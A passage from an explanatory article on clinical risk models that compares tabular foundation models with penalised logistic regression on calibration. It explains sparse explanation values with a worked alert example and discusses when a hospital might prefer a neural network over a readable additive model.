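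Newer networks may do better when data are scarce. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables. Ebrahim also simulated the patients, so their true risks were known. In 48 scenarios, the calibration error of the main network, TabPFN-3.5, was within a preset margin of penalised logistic regression's in 44 and lower in 4. All four had only 200 training patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. With 200 patients, the additive model did worst of all. Its average errors ranged from 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points across event rates, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for penalised logistic regression. Curves take more data to learn than straight lines, so an additive model may not be the safe choice for a small hospital.

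In a second set of 1,000 randomly drawn designs, each pretrained network was clearly better calibrated than penalised logistic regression in a quarter to two fifths of the designs, mostly those with small samples and many features. None of the models was well calibrated when the event rate differed between the development data and new patients. In one stroke dataset, the typical error was 20 to 22 percentage points, and recalibration on 500 local patients cut it to about 2 points.

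### Few reasons for one decision

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer a middle course in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*. Their explanations identify the few features that account for a decision, such as whether to raise an alert, rather than explaining the risk itself. Rudin is a co-author, so the paper also qualifies the claim that explanations of a complicated model must be wrong.

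The method compares the patient with a reference, such as the average person who would not trigger an alert. It then computes two sparse explanation values (SEVs). SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the patient's features that must change to their reference values to cancel the alert. SEV⁺ starts from the reference and is the fewest of the patient's values needed to trigger the alert.

Suppose an alert sounds at a risk of 10%, and the reference patient has log-odds of −3, a risk of 4.7%. A second patient's lactate adds 1.2 to the log-odds, urine output adds 0.5 and age adds 0.4, which makes the risk 29%. Giving the reference patient the second patient's lactate value raises the risk to 14%, so SEV⁺ is 1. Returning the second patient's lactate to the reference value lowers the risk only to 10.9%, so the alert still sounds. Returning age to its reference value as well lowers the risk to 7.6%, so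 SEV⁻ is 2.

Anyone can verify such an explanation by running the model, so it is exact for the comparison it makes. But it does not establish sufficiency. Lactate alone triggers the alert when every other input is at its reference value, but it might not in a younger patient. The explanation also depends on the threshold and gives no rates of change.

Sun and colleagues found that ordinary models often have low counts already. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a neural network had an average SEV⁺ of 1.04 and SEV⁻ of 1.58. They then added a penalty to training. For SEV⁻, the penalty is smaller when changing a single feature is enough to reverse a positive decision. On the Adult Income data, this brought both counts down to 1 for every positive decision, with negligible loss of accuracy. They report similar reductions on other datasets, including MIMIC-III.

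The counts rise when some features cannot be used in explanations. When explanations of a rearrest model excluded age and sex, 34% of positive decisions had no explanation. Training reduced this to 3%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. Causal links between features are another limit, because a real patient's lactate may not return to normal while blood pressure stays low. An SEV⁻ of 1 for everyone also has a drawback in clinical use, because for each patient who should trigger an alert, replacing one particular measurement with a typical value, perhaps through a data-entry error, would prevent the alert.

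### When a network would be worth it

The extra accuracy is useful only if it improves decisions at the threshold the hospital uses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will die and staff can review the 200 with the highest predicted risk. If the predicted log-odds are normally distributed with equal variance among survivors and non-survivors, raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 brings about two more of the 100 into the review. The intensive-care gap, from 0.728 to 0.803, would bring in about 12 more. A single undetected fault like the asthma one could easily harm more than two patients, but reviewing 12 more of the patients who will die would be a strong reason to consider the more accurate model.

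The network should be compared with the best readable model, usually an additive one if there are enough data. The hospital should recalibrate both models for local patients and compare them on later admissions. If the network still prevents substantially more wrong decisions, an approximate explanation may be acceptable, provided that developers have searched the network for treatment effects and other faults. An easy way to begin that search is to fit an additive model to the same records and test whether the network has learned any suspicious patterns that appear in the model's curves. This is useful even if the hospital never uses the additive model for predictions.

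The clinical decision should also not depend on the coefficients. A network that chooses which patients a doctor sees first can be useful even if its list of three features is incomplete, as long as patients with low scores still receive ordinary care. If clinicians would use the list to choose a treatment or to send someone home, a small gain in AUC does not justify using the network.
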